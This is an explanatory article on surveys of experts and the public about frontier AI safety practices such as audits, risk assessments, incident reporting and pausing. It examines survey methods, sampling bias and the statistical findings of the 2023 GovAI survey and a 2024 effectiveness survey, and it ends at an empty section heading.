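# Expert and public surveys on frontier AI safety practices

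## What do surveys on AI safety practices ask, and whom?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Safety practices are the policies, tests and organisational arrangements these companies use to try to reduce risk, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or letting outsiders examine it. Since 2023, researchers and polling organisations have asked specialists, AI researchers in general and the public about lists of these practices, and groups of scientists have signed joint statements calling for some of them. Most of the surveys have found large majorities in favour. How informative these majorities are depends on who answered and exactly what they agreed to.

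### From training to release

A developer makes a frontier model in stages. It first trains the model for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, which process a very large body of text, code and images and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Staff test the result, and often start using it in their own work, before the company releases it, either as an online service or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. After release, the company watches how people use the model and issues updates.

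The practices attach to different points on this path. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, put fifty of them to a group of specialists, and their list is a convenient guide to what each one involves. (They wrote of "AGI labs", companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.)

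A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong with a model and judges how likely and how bad it would be. A company can do one before training starts and another, called a pre-deployment risk assessment, before release. Much of the evidence for the pre-deployment assessment comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do specific harmful things, such as help with a cyberattack or a weapon. In red teaming, which is less scripted, people deliberately attack or misuse the system to find its weaknesses, including ones nobody thought to test for.

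A third-party audit is done by people who do not work for the developer. It can examine the model or the company's governance, meaning who makes decisions and who can block them. Respondents who are asked only about "audits" have to guess which kind is meant. Schuett and colleagues asked about the two separately.

In the version of pausing that Schuett and colleagues used, a developer should stop the development process if it detects "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", a threshold the item does not define. This proposal is much narrower than the halt for all developers that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for in an open letter of March 2023.

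Two more practices concern what developers tell outsiders. Publishing results means releasing at least a summary of risk assessments and outside examinations; Schuett and colleagues exempted material that would reveal trade secrets or itself create a significant risk. Incident reporting means telling authorities or other developers about accidents and near misses. Both can happen well before public release, since a company can have an accident with a new model while using it internally. A question about testing "before release" does not cover that period of internal use, which is why the list of fifty has a separate item on treating internal use like outside release.

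### Who answers

The evidence comes from four sources, and they support different conclusions.

Surveys of hand-picked specialists use a purposive sample, in which researchers choose respondents for their expertise rather than at random. Schuett and colleagues chose sectors, then organisations within them, then individuals, and added some unaffiliated people. They invited 92 people, and 51 answered. Such respondents usually know what the questions are about, but a quarter of the 51 chose "I don't know" on "enterprise risk management", a general framework for handling risk across a company. A survey like this can show where people close to the subject agree and which proposals divide them, but not what experts in general think, because the researchers decide who counts as an expert. Schuett and colleagues concede that their list was probably biased towards people they knew, and that it leaned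 towards specialists in AI safety and governance, at the expense of, say, safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power.

Surveys of published AI researchers choose whom to contact from publication records rather than hand-picking experts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part in October 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a later edition from 2024. These surveys reach well beyond people who work on the risks of AI. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. But the respondents' expertise is in building AI systems, and it may not extend to subjects such as auditing a company. The surveys also mostly ask for forecasts of how fast AI will progress and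 how well or badly it will turn out. On safety, Grace and colleagues report broad agreement that research on reducing risks deserves a higher priority, but that doesn't show what respondents think of specific practices such as incident reporting.

Public polls measure what people want from companies and governments. They also give some evidence of what voters might tolerate or demand. They are poor evidence of whether a practice works, since many respondents will first hear of it from the survey question.

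A joint statement is a fixed text that people sign publicly, so signatories put their reputations at stake in a way that respondents to an anonymous questionnaire do not. It can show that particular people, who may disagree about much else, accept the same sentence. It cannot show what percentage of people agree, because readers don't know how many read the text and declined to sign. Signatories also have no way to indicate that they agree with only part of it.

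### Four ways to ask about one practice

Take an outside audit before release, with questions invented for the purpose.

In an agree/disagree question, respondents rate a statement, such as "AI companies should have outsiders audit powerful models before releasing them", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This statement doesn't mention any drawbacks or alternatives. Researchers often convert the answers to numbers. Schuett and colleagues scored them from −2 to 2, so an average of 1 corresponds to "somewhat agree".

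A support/oppose question might be, "Would you support or oppose a law that requires AI companies to have outsiders audit powerful models before release?" Respondents are now judging a policy rather than a standard of good conduct, but they can still say yes without giving anything up.

In a forced-choice question, respondents weigh a safety practice against a drawback. For example, they might choose between the government requiring outside audits, even if new models arrive later, and companies releasing new models as quickly as possible, even without outside audits. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a survey in which Gallup, the American polling company, used this form. Respondents chose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development, and developing AI faster, even if that meant fewer rules. The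 result depends partly on which drawback the question writer picks, such as slower progress in general or falling behind a rival country.

A conjoint experiment shows the respondent two complete proposals and asks which is better:

| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit before release | Required | Not required |
| Who checks compliance | Government agency | Industry body |
| Expected delay to new models | Six months | None |

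A computer then reshuffles the features at random to make further pairs for the respondent. Proposals with and without an audit are therefore alike on average in everything else, so the difference in how often people choose them measures the audit's effect.

The resulting percentages are easy to misread. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals in nine pairs. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or technological innovation. People chose safety proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This slightly understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs, which pulls the figures towards 50%. Where the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The other 40% of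 choices do not necessarily show opposition to safety rules. The same respondents also rated every proposal from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. The choices show what people prefer when they cannot have both, and the ratings show how much they like each, so a headline that quotes only one can mislead.

### How far the answers can be off

Sampling error is the difference between a random sample and the whole population that arises by chance. Pollsters express it as a margin of error, which Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, explain as the range in which the true answer likely falls. For a simple random sample, with the usual 95% level of confidence, the formula is

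margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of people asked. For 1,000 people and an even split, p(1 − p) is 0.25; dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, the square root is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031. The margin is therefore about 3 percentage points either way, and a result of 50% stands for something between 47% and 53%. For a subgroup of 250 people in the same poll the margin doubles to about 6 points. The 95% refers to the method: as AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) explains, if a pollster repeated the poll many times in the same way, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. (AAPOR is the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the professional body of US pollsters.)

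The margin of error formula covers only chance. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) puts the average real error at close to twice the stated margin, because some people have no chance of selection, some decline to take part and some misunderstand the question. An error of 6 points matters a great deal when the split is 52 to 48, but hardly matters when four-fifths of the public are on one side.

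Non-response, the failure of selected people to answer, is a bigger worry in surveys of experts. Suppose that 15% of the researchers on a list answer and that 90% of these favour audits. These supporters make up 13.5% of the list. Depending on what the other 85% think, the true share could be anywhere from 13.5% to 98.5%. Both extremes are implausible, but applying the 90% figure to the whole list relies heavily on the assumption that those who didn't answer resemble those who did.

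Grace and colleagues achieved a response rate of 15% in 2023. They paid participants, revealed little about the content in advance and looked for signs of bias, but found none that would change the results much. Other surveys of AI experts have had lower rates. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites a rate of 4% for another large survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which had 111 respondents and a rate of about 10%, notes that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. That would raise the measured agreement with safety practices.

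Many polls of the public use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer online surveys, and weight the answers afterwards so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Lundgren and Tallberg used a commercial online panel with quotas for age, gender and education. A probability sample gives each member of the population a known chance of selection. In an earlier test against 28 benchmarks, Pew Research Center found an average error of 2.6 points for probability-based panels and 5.8 for opt-in samples. Weighting cannot add people whom the panel could never reach. OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, notes that people without internet access have no chance of joining an opt-in panel.

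AAPOR long held that pollsters should not report a margin of error for opt-in samples. It relaxed the rule in 2015, and AAPOR (2016) allows measures of precision if the pollster describes the statistical model behind them in detail. But Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, still quotes AAPOR's earlier position that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading".

The margin of error has no clear meaning for a survey of hand-picked experts. For 51 respondents, the formula gives about 14 percentage points either way, but it describes how random samples from a population vary, and here the researchers drew up a list of names instead. Adding more experts in the same way would shrink the calculated margin but not reduce the bias of the list. Schuett and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals around their averages, which give a sense of how widely the answers vary. Applying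 those intervals to all experts requires assuming that the 51 behave like a random sample.

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, and it affects every kind of sample. In a comparison described in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales*, people scored lower on half of the positively worded questions when they rated how well a description fitted them than when they agreed or disagreed with it. People are inclined to agree with statements like "AI companies should assess risks" without much thought. Evidence from AI surveys themselves is needed to show how much such wording affects answers about AI.

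### Good, effective, required, or backed in a bill

A respondent who agrees that developers should commission an outside audit before release is saying that the practice is good, something a responsible company would do. She may still doubt that audits would make serious harm less likely, for example because she doubts that today's auditors would catch the worst problems. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held alongside their survey, participants listed the lack of proper criteria for model audits and dangerous-capability evaluations among the obstacles to establishing best practices.

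People who think audits are good and effective may still not want them required by law, for example because they fear that a statute would lock in immature methods. This gap also appears among the public. Vigers and Lall report that 97% of Americans want AI safety and security to be subject to rules, but only 54% say the US government should make the rules for private companies. Almost as many, 53%, want companies to draw up a shared set together. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. The poll did not cover which specific rules people support.

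Supporting a particular bill means agreeing to even more, because a bill has to specify which companies it covers, which agency enforces it, what the penalties are and when the duties begin. The fifty statements in the survey by Schuett and colleagues did not cover these details. The researchers note that some respondents may have read "should" as meaning now and others as meaning some years ahead, when more powerful systems are close. Someone who strongly agrees that developers should commission audits can therefore consistently oppose an audit bill because of its definition of a large developer, its penalties or its starting date.

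## What did the 2023 survey of AI laboratory and governance experts find?

By spring 2023 several companies had said publicly that they meant to build AGI, but nobody had settled which precautions they should take. Schuett and colleagues, seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wanted to find out which practices already had broad support among specialists and which needed more work. They hoped that companies would adopt the well-supported ones voluntarily, and that standards bodies and eventually legislators would build on them.

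### How the survey worked

The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded, a rate of 55.4%, which is several times what surveys of AI researchers usually achieve. The researchers judged expertise mainly by publications and roles at relevant organisations, though they also considered who was likely to be available and willing to take part.

Twenty-five of the respondents worked at AGI labs, a term used broadly to include Microsoft and Meta as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Thirteen worked in academia and thirteen at think tanks or other non-profits, while nobody selected "government". Some respondents chose more than one category. About half of the respondents were therefore judging what their own employers, or their employers' close competitors, ought to do. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, eleven worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic.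 None listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta as an employer, although some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked there.

Every statement had the form "AGI labs should ...". The researchers drew the fifty statements from practices that individual labs already followed, practices labs had announced, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Thirty statements were compulsory and twenty were optional, with 36 to 39 people answering each optional one. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which leaves at most 22 seconds per statement for someone who answered only the compulsory ones and 13 seconds for someone who answered all fifty.

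The averages, on a scale from −2 to 2, exclude people who answered "I don't know", while the percentages count them as not agreeing. This makes a large difference for a few items. On enterprise risk management, 29 of 51 people (57%) agreed, but excluding the 13 who answered "I don't know" raises agreement to 29 of 38 (76%).

### What the respondents agreed with

More than half of the respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with 49 of the 50 statements, and more than half strongly agreed with 28 of them. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement, and the mean score was 1.39, between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". Respondents disagreed in 103 (4.5%) of their 2,285 answers.

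The table gives a selection from the top of the list to the bottom.

| What labs should do | Average | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know | People answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a model's risks before deployment | 1.90 | 98% | 0% | 0% | 51 |
| Run dangerous-capability evaluations | 1.88 | 98% | 0% | 2% | 51 |
| Commission third-party audits of models before deployment | 1.80 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 51 |
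| Commission external red teams before deployment | 1.76 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 51 |
| Report accidents and near misses | 1.72 | 96% | 2% | 2% | 51 |
| Pause development if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.61 | 92% | 4% | 0% | 51 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless shown to be safe | 1.25 | 84% | 14% | 0% | 51 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 1.06 | 78% | 10% | 4% | 51 |
| Treat internal use like outside release | 0.97 | 78% | 8% | 3% | 36 |
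| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.90 | 73% | 10% | 6% | 51 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine models before deployment | 0.72 | 59% | 15% | 18% | 39 |
| Avoid deploying models far more capable than existing ones | 0.64 | 57% | 16% | 11% | 37 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 42% | 13% | 16% | 38 |

The exact order near the top means little, because the five highest averages lie within 0.14 points of one another and their standard errors (a measure of how much such averages vary by chance) range from 0.05 to 0.09. The drop from the top of the list to the bottom is much too large to attribute to chance. It also suggests that the high scores are not due solely to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. That bias is a natural concern here because agreeing always means favouring more safety.

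Two statements drew almost the same level of agreement, but the responses were distributed differently. About 86% of respondents agreed that labs should avoid creating hype when they release models, and 84% agreed that labs should not open-source powerful models (publish them for anyone to download) without showing that this is safe. Most of the agreement on hype was mild, with 27 people agreeing somewhat, 17 agreeing strongly, and only one disagreeing. Opinion on open-sourcing was more divided. While 29 people agreed strongly, seven disagreed, which was among the highest levels of disagreement with any statement.

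### Where support ran thin

Notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model was the one statement without a majority. Of the 38 people who answered, 4 agreed strongly and 12 somewhat, which makes 16 of 38, or 42%. Eleven neither agreed nor disagreed, 4 disagreed somewhat, 1 disagreed strongly and 6 didn't know. The average leaves out the last six:

(4 × 2 + 12 × 1 + 11 × 0 + 4 × (−1) + 1 × (−2)) / 32 = 14 / 32 ≈ 0.44

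Even among the 32 respondents with a view, only half agreed. But fairly few disagreed, and most of those who didn't agree were neutral or unsure.

Of the respondents, 96% agreed that labs should report accidents and near misses to governments and to other labs, and 92% agreed that labs should share information about security threats with one another. They seem to have been more hesitant about labs telling others of a launch in advance. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain this hesitation well, because lab staff gave the proposal an average score of 0.7, close to the 0.8 from academics and above the 0.0 from people in civil society. Lab staff were also much more supportive of letting rival labs examine their models before deployment (1.2, against 0.3 for academics and 0.2 for civil society). Both statements were optional, so these averages come from small groups and a few people could have shifted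 them.

Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons. They suggest that some may have doubted that labs would ever notify each other. Against this doubt, they point out that OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude on the same day, which they think was probably not a coincidence. This is weak evidence that labs warned each other, because two companies watching the same market could also have rushed to release on the same date.

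Respondents disagreed most often (16%) with the statement about capability jumps, which would have a company hold back a model because it is much better than anything else available. The company would then give up the advantage it had spent money to obtain. On treating internal use like outside release, 78% agreed but only 28% agreed strongly, whereas 92% strongly agreed with assessing risks before deployment.

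### Did lab staff agree more than the others?

*New Survey*, a summary that Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues published in June 2023, reported that the experts closest to the technology seemed to agree with the practices most. The averages were 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The evidence for this pattern is weak, but it would be an important finding if right, because one might expect the people whom the practices would constrain to be the least enthusiastic.

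The researchers compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney test. Its statistic, U, is the number of pairs, each with one member from each group, in which the member of the first group has the higher score, with ties counting half. U therefore cannot exceed the total number of pairs, which is 25 × 13 = 325 for 25 lab staff and 13 academics. The paper gives U as 325,295, which is above this maximum.

The test must therefore have compared individual ratings, with each person contributing dozens. Lab staff could have given up to 25 × 50 = 1,250 ratings and academics up to 650, which allows up to 812,500 pairs. This still does not explain the other significant result, between lab staff and civil society, for which the paper reports a U of 1,106,715. That would require at least 18 people in the civil society group, but the paper reports 13. Either the U figure or the group size must be wrong.

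Pooling the ratings matters because one person's ratings are not independent. Someone who readily ticks "strongly agree" may do so forty times, and the test then counts that one habit as forty pieces of evidence. This affects the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were alike. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for both comparisons, which make chance look like a very unlikely explanation.

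A standard correction shows how misleading this can be. Pooling overstates the amount of information by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person. Respondents gave about 45 answers each. Suppose that ρ is 0.2, a value picked for illustration. The factor is then 1 + 44 × 0.2 = 9.8, so the 2,285 answers carry about as much information as 233 independent ones, and the true standard errors are √9.8 ≈ 3.1 times as large as the test assumes. A p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3.3 standard errors. After the correction this becomes about 1.05 standard errors, with a p-value of around 0.29. The actual p-values may have been far below 0.001, in which case some of the significance could survive. But the test as the researchers ran it cannot settle the question. Giving each respondent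 a single average score and comparing 25 scores with 13 would have avoided the problem.

There is also reason to doubt the averages themselves. The paper includes a table of each sector's average for each statement, and averaging those figures across all fifty statements gives 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academics slightly ahead. The table covers 11 people in each of the two smaller groups, while the text has 13, which may partly explain the discrepancy for those groups. It does not explain why the same 25 lab staff average 1.54 in the text and 1.42 in the table. Weighting each statement by the number of lab staff who answered it raises their average only to about 1.44. The more cautious reading is that lab staff supported the list about as much as everyone else.

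Lab staff differed more from the other respondents on some individual practices. They were less supportive of pausing when dangerous capabilities appear (an average of 1.4, against 1.9 for the others), registering large training runs with a state body (0.9 against 1.3), and notifying a state body before deployment (0.5, against 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society). On average they still favoured all three practices, which would have required them to stop work or inform a government before going ahead. They were more supportive than the others of giving independent researchers access to deployed models (1.4 against 0.9).

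None of these gaps was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. This is only weak evidence that the sectors agree, because the groups were small and, as the researchers warn, the tests may have lacked sensitivity. The gap on pausing is about two and a half times its standard error, which would be notable if the question had been chosen in advance. But with fifty questions, we would expect chance alone to produce two or three gaps of about two standard errors or more. The pattern of answers is plausible enough to test on a larger group, but too uncertain to rely on until then.

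### What 98% stands for

The most quoted result is that 98% of the experts agreed with certain practices. Seven statements reached that figure, with 50 of 51 respondents agreeing with each: the four at the top of the table, plus safety restrictions on models after deployment, monitoring of deployed systems, and internal review of research before publication.

Of the 92 experts invited, 41 did not answer. If all 41 had disagreed, support would have been 54% (50 of 92). If they had split evenly, it would have been about 77%, and if all had agreed, 99% (91 of 92). Support among all 92 would probably have been well above 54%.

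Non-response is less of a problem here than in most expert surveys. Sixteen of the fifty statements, including those on incident reporting and pausing, each had the agreement of at least 47 people, more than half of everyone invited, so they would keep their majority even if every non-respondent disagreed.

The guarantee covers only the 92 people on a list that probably favoured the researchers' acquaintances. The researchers argue that the field was small and that the 92 included many of its leading experts. That is a fair response to the complaint that 51 respondents is a small sample, but it is less convincing on bias. Most people in AGI safety and governance in 2023 had entered the field because they thought the risks were serious, and one named respondent gave GovAI, the researchers' own organisation, as an affiliation.

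### Agreement without details or costs

The wording of the statements is a harder problem. Respondents rated their agreement that labs should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions and take "adequate" measures against espionage. It is hard to disagree with a measure defined as appropriate, and two people can both strongly agree while having entirely different restrictions or dates in mind.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that this abstract wording raised agreement, but they regard the high agreement as "a feature, not a bug". They think a survey like this should establish which ideas have broad support, and others can then work out the details. This is reasonable if the aim is to decide which practices to develop further, but the 98% agreement is not evidence for any specific audit rule.

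Vague wording does not fully explain the agreement. The statement that labs should commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models is fairly concrete, and only one person disagreed with it. The researchers also think vagueness slightly lowered support for releasing models in stages, because that statement was too general and the right approach depends on the circumstances. Without knowing respondents' reasons, one cannot tell which proposals vague wording helped and which it hurt.

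The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, commissioned two evaluations of the paper. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both evaluators rated it highly and considered it valuable for policy, and that the second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest. In *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the anonymous evaluator's main concerns were that safety-minded people may have been over-represented and that abstract agreement is hard to interpret as support for implementing a practice. The evaluator asked, for example, whether respondents would still have backed red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed product releases.

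Respondents could agree with all fifty practices and never had to rank them. They also proposed another fifty, including protecting whistleblowers and keeping logs of people's interactions with AI systems. Only two of the new proposals, an internal review board and a "merge-and-assist" clause, came from more than one respondent. A merge-and-assist clause is a promise to stop competing with a rival that is closer to AGI and help it instead. A company with money and staff for only ten practices could use the average levels of agreement to help choose them, but these averages don't show how much risk each practice would remove for the money.

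The second evaluator pointed to a possible circularity, because the researchers had taken some of the statements from what labs were already doing or planning and then put them to a group that included many lab employees. The results partly fit this concern. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used red teaming by 2023 and were working on dangerous-capability evaluations, and both practices scored near the top. The researchers found no public sign that any lab had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team, and these scored between 1.3 and 1.4. But they also found no public information on whether labs reported safety incidents, and incident reporting scored 1.7. Familiarity may have raised the scores of some practices without being necessary for strong support.

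The researchers write that their findings suggest labs need to improve their risk management. One of the evaluators had some sympathy with this claim but did not see how it followed from the results. The objection is correct, strictly speaking, because the survey measured what respondents thought labs should do. The claim that labs fell short rests on the researchers' separate reading of public information about the companies.

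Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, although the evaluations came with a call for a follow-up with more careful sampling and questions. In 2024 Risto Uuk and colleagues asked specialists how effective and feasible a different list of measures would be. *Expert Survey* (2025) still cited the original as the example of published expert opinion on governance practices, but its own questions were about priorities in technical research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, far more than the original, but its subject was which risks deserve priority. The fifty averages therefore describe opinion in the spring of 2023, before most of the laws and company policies that now deal with these practices existed.

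### Why agreement might not lead to adoption

On 5 May 2023, while the survey was still open, the researchers held a one-hour online workshop for the people they had invited. Twenty-one attended, under a rule against revealing who had said what. The researchers also reminded people at the workshop to fill in the survey, so some respondents may have answered after hearing the discussion.

Participants discussed obstacles to best practices. One suggested separating the difficulty of working out what the best practices are from the difficulty of getting companies to follow them. The obstacles to working them out were a lack of agreed definitions, the speed at which the field was changing, and disagreement about how soon AGI might arrive. More research and discussion could reduce some of these obstacles.

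The obstacles to adoption could stop a company from doing something that everyone in it agrees is right. Participants named collective action problems first. A lab may be willing to accept lower profits in return for more safety, but only if its competitors do the same; otherwise it loses business and the risk from the others remains. The incentive to race makes this worse, because several labs can each believe that if they slow down, a less responsible one among the others will develop the technology first. Someone who reasons like this could agree that labs should pause when dangerous capabilities appear and still not want to be the first to pause. Participants proposed binding regulation as one solution, together with third parties that would check whether labs followed the practices.

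Labs could also try to solve the problem by agreeing among themselves, but participants saw a risk under antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. A regulator might see a joint pause, or an agreement to tell each other about launches in advance, as collusion. The last obstacle was liability. A lab that looks hard for risks, records what it finds and publishes a summary may create more evidence for a future lawsuit against itself than a lab that never looked.

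## Do other specialists think the same practices would work?

The 2023 respondents said what labs should do, but not how much they expected the practices to reduce harm. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and other serious threats to public health; and harmful bias and discrimination. The categories come from the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The questions covered only the largest general-purpose models, which at the time were GPT-4o and its main rivals.

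### A different list and different people

Uuk and colleagues drew their list from academic papers, company reports and policy documents. They selected measures by their own judgement, considering factors such as whether a measure could plausibly reduce risk, whether experts had already recommended it, and whether there were signs that it had worked in similar settings. In June 2024, 15 people rated the 37 measures in an early version of the list before a workshop at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers used those ratings to refine the list.

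They also picked the respondents by hand. Of the 303 people they invited, 76 (25%) answered, less than half the response rate of the 2023 survey. Academics made up 40.8% of the respondents and staff of non-profit organisations 39.5%. Only six people (7.9%) worked in industry, whereas about half of the 2023 respondents worked at AGI labs. This is partly because only about one in nine of the industry experts invited answered, compared with more than one in four of the academics and non-profit staff. The researchers warn that the shortage of industry respondents may have biased the answers towards caution and left out people who know what the measures involve in practice.

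The respondents covered more fields than the 2023 respondents did. Of the 76, 29 specialised in AI safety, 14 in discrimination, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in CBRN risks and 8 in critical infrastructure. But everyone rated every measure for all four risks, so, for example, 64 of the 76 ratings of audits against CBRN risks came from people with a different specialism.

### Support depends on the risk

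The table gives the percentage of respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed that a measure would reduce each risk. It contains the best-known measures, the least popular ones and two whose ratings varied a lot.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% |
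| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% |
| Third-party audit before deployment | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% |
| Whistleblower protection | 72% | 66% | 75% | 70% |
| Externally set risk thresholds | 72% | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Restrictions on a model's capabilities | 72% | 49% | 75% | 33% |
| Careful selection of training data | 51% | 41% | 71% | 66% |
| Registering large training runs in advance | 42% | 32% | 46% | 34% |
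| Training a model to be harmless | 37% | 37% | 46% | 51% |
| Unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model) | 37% | 16% | 50% | 26% |

A third party would set the thresholds in the fifth row, and development or deployment would halt as soon as a model crossed one.

Respondents also left about 120 pages of comments, which the researchers summarised partly with an AI model and then checked. Many experts compared incident reporting to the systems used in aviation and valued it particularly for security-related risks. This fits the ratings, which are about 20 points higher for critical sectors and CBRN risks than for the other two risk areas. A plausible reason is that a cyberattack or a near miss with a pathogen is a distinct event that one company can report and others can learn from, while a gradual change in political debate is much harder to write up as an incident.

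Some experts thought that audits alone might not be enough for complex, long-term or systemic risks, which may be why audits scored lowest on democratic processes. Several worried about who would carry out pre-deployment risk assessments, since a company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding it safe. Others pointed out that nobody can foresee every risk of a new model. Restrictions on capabilities had the widest spread, from 33% for bias to 75% for CBRN risks. This makes sense because a model may need a good deal of scientific ability to help someone make a weapon, but can discriminate against job applicants without any advanced ability.

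Low support for a measure sometimes reflected uncertainty or neutrality as well as disagreement. Of the 76 experts who rated unlearning for democratic processes, 12 agreed that it would help, 20 disagreed, 18 were neutral, 20 didn't know and six thought it was not yet technically feasible. At least 91% of respondents considered each measure feasible.

Respondents also had to choose the ten measures that would work best together, so they had to prioritize among good ideas. Incident reporting, audits and pre-deployment risk assessments were again the most popular choices, each appearing in more than 40% of the selections. That isn't necessarily a strong preference, because a random choice of ten from the 27 measures would include any given one 37% of the time.

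### Two questions about the same audit

In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% of respondents agreed that labs should commission third-party audits of models before deployment. In 2024, between 62% and 87% agreed that such audits would reduce a given risk. The two sets of figures come from different groups of people, so they can't show how many experts support audits they consider useless.

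The two surveys also asked different questions. Someone who thinks audits would reduce CBRN risks but do nothing for elections still has a good reason to want audits. It therefore makes sense to compare the 98% with the highest of the four figures, 87%, which is 11 points lower. Several things could explain a gap of that size, including the different respondents, the 18 months between the surveys, and the "not feasible" option, which the 2023 questionnaire lacked.

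Comparing answers within the 2024 survey gives firmer evidence because the people and the measure stay the same. Sixty-six respondents agreed that audits would reduce CBRN risks and 47 agreed that they would reduce risks to democratic processes, so at least 19 people, a quarter of the group, agreed with the first statement but not the second. Eleven people somewhat disagreed that audits would reduce risks to democratic processes, whereas in 2023 only one person disagreed that labs should commission audits. Experts therefore distinguish between risks when asked about each one, and a question about what labs "should" do hides these distinctions.

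The gap between the surveys also varies by practice. It is only five points for incident reporting, which 96% said in 2023 that labs should do and 91% said in 2024 would reduce CBRN risks. It is at least 32 points for registering large training runs. In 2023, 78% thought labs should register them with a state body, but in 2024 no more than 46% thought registration would reduce any one of the four risks. A more sceptical group of respondents would not by itself explain such uneven drops. A likelier explanation is that registration lets a government see who is training what, without making any model safer. People can want it as a basis for other rules and still doubt that it would prevent harm directly.

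The two surveys are not independent. Noemi Dreksler of GovAI worked on both, and the researchers used GovAI's report on the 2023 survey as one of the sources for the 2024 list. This helps explain why the lists overlap, and respondents could not rate a useful practice that was missing from both. But the choice of practices did not determine how people rated them. The 2024 survey included few industry staff, and most respondents specialised in something other than AI safety, yet they also placed incident reporting, risk assessments and audits near the top. This adds some support to the 2023 ranking, though less than if the 2024 list had been written independently.

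### Assuming that everyone does their job

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This sensibly separates the value of a measure from the difficulty of introducing it, but it means that the 62–87% reflects respondents' judgement of good audits and is weak evidence about the audits companies would actually get. In their comments, respondents pointed to the lack of standard methods for evaluating models and to the need for independent, expert auditors.

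Respondents in 2024 agreed less often than those in 2023, even though under this assumption they were judging a best-case version of each practice, which should have raised their agreement.

Conditions so far have been far from the best case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence by a large international group of experts, describes the safety frameworks that set out how companies will manage severe risks. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow these frameworks, partly because there are no standardised external audits and companies publish little information. The report also cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

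A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the assumption can matter. Suppose that a competent audit reduces the risk from a model by 30%, that audits cover 60% of models and that half of the audits are competent. If every model is equally risky and poor audits achieve nothing, the total risk falls by

0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.09

or 9%. An expert who believed all this could strongly agree that audits work under the conditions of the survey while expecting them to remove less than a tenth of the risk in practice. Poor audits could even do harm, if a company or a regulator took a clean report as proof of safety.

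The 30% in this example is also the size of an effect, which respondents weren't asked to estimate. They said how strongly they agreed that a measure would reduce a risk. A person can be certain that a measure would help a little, so high agreement doesn't imply a large expected effect.

### Surveys since 2024

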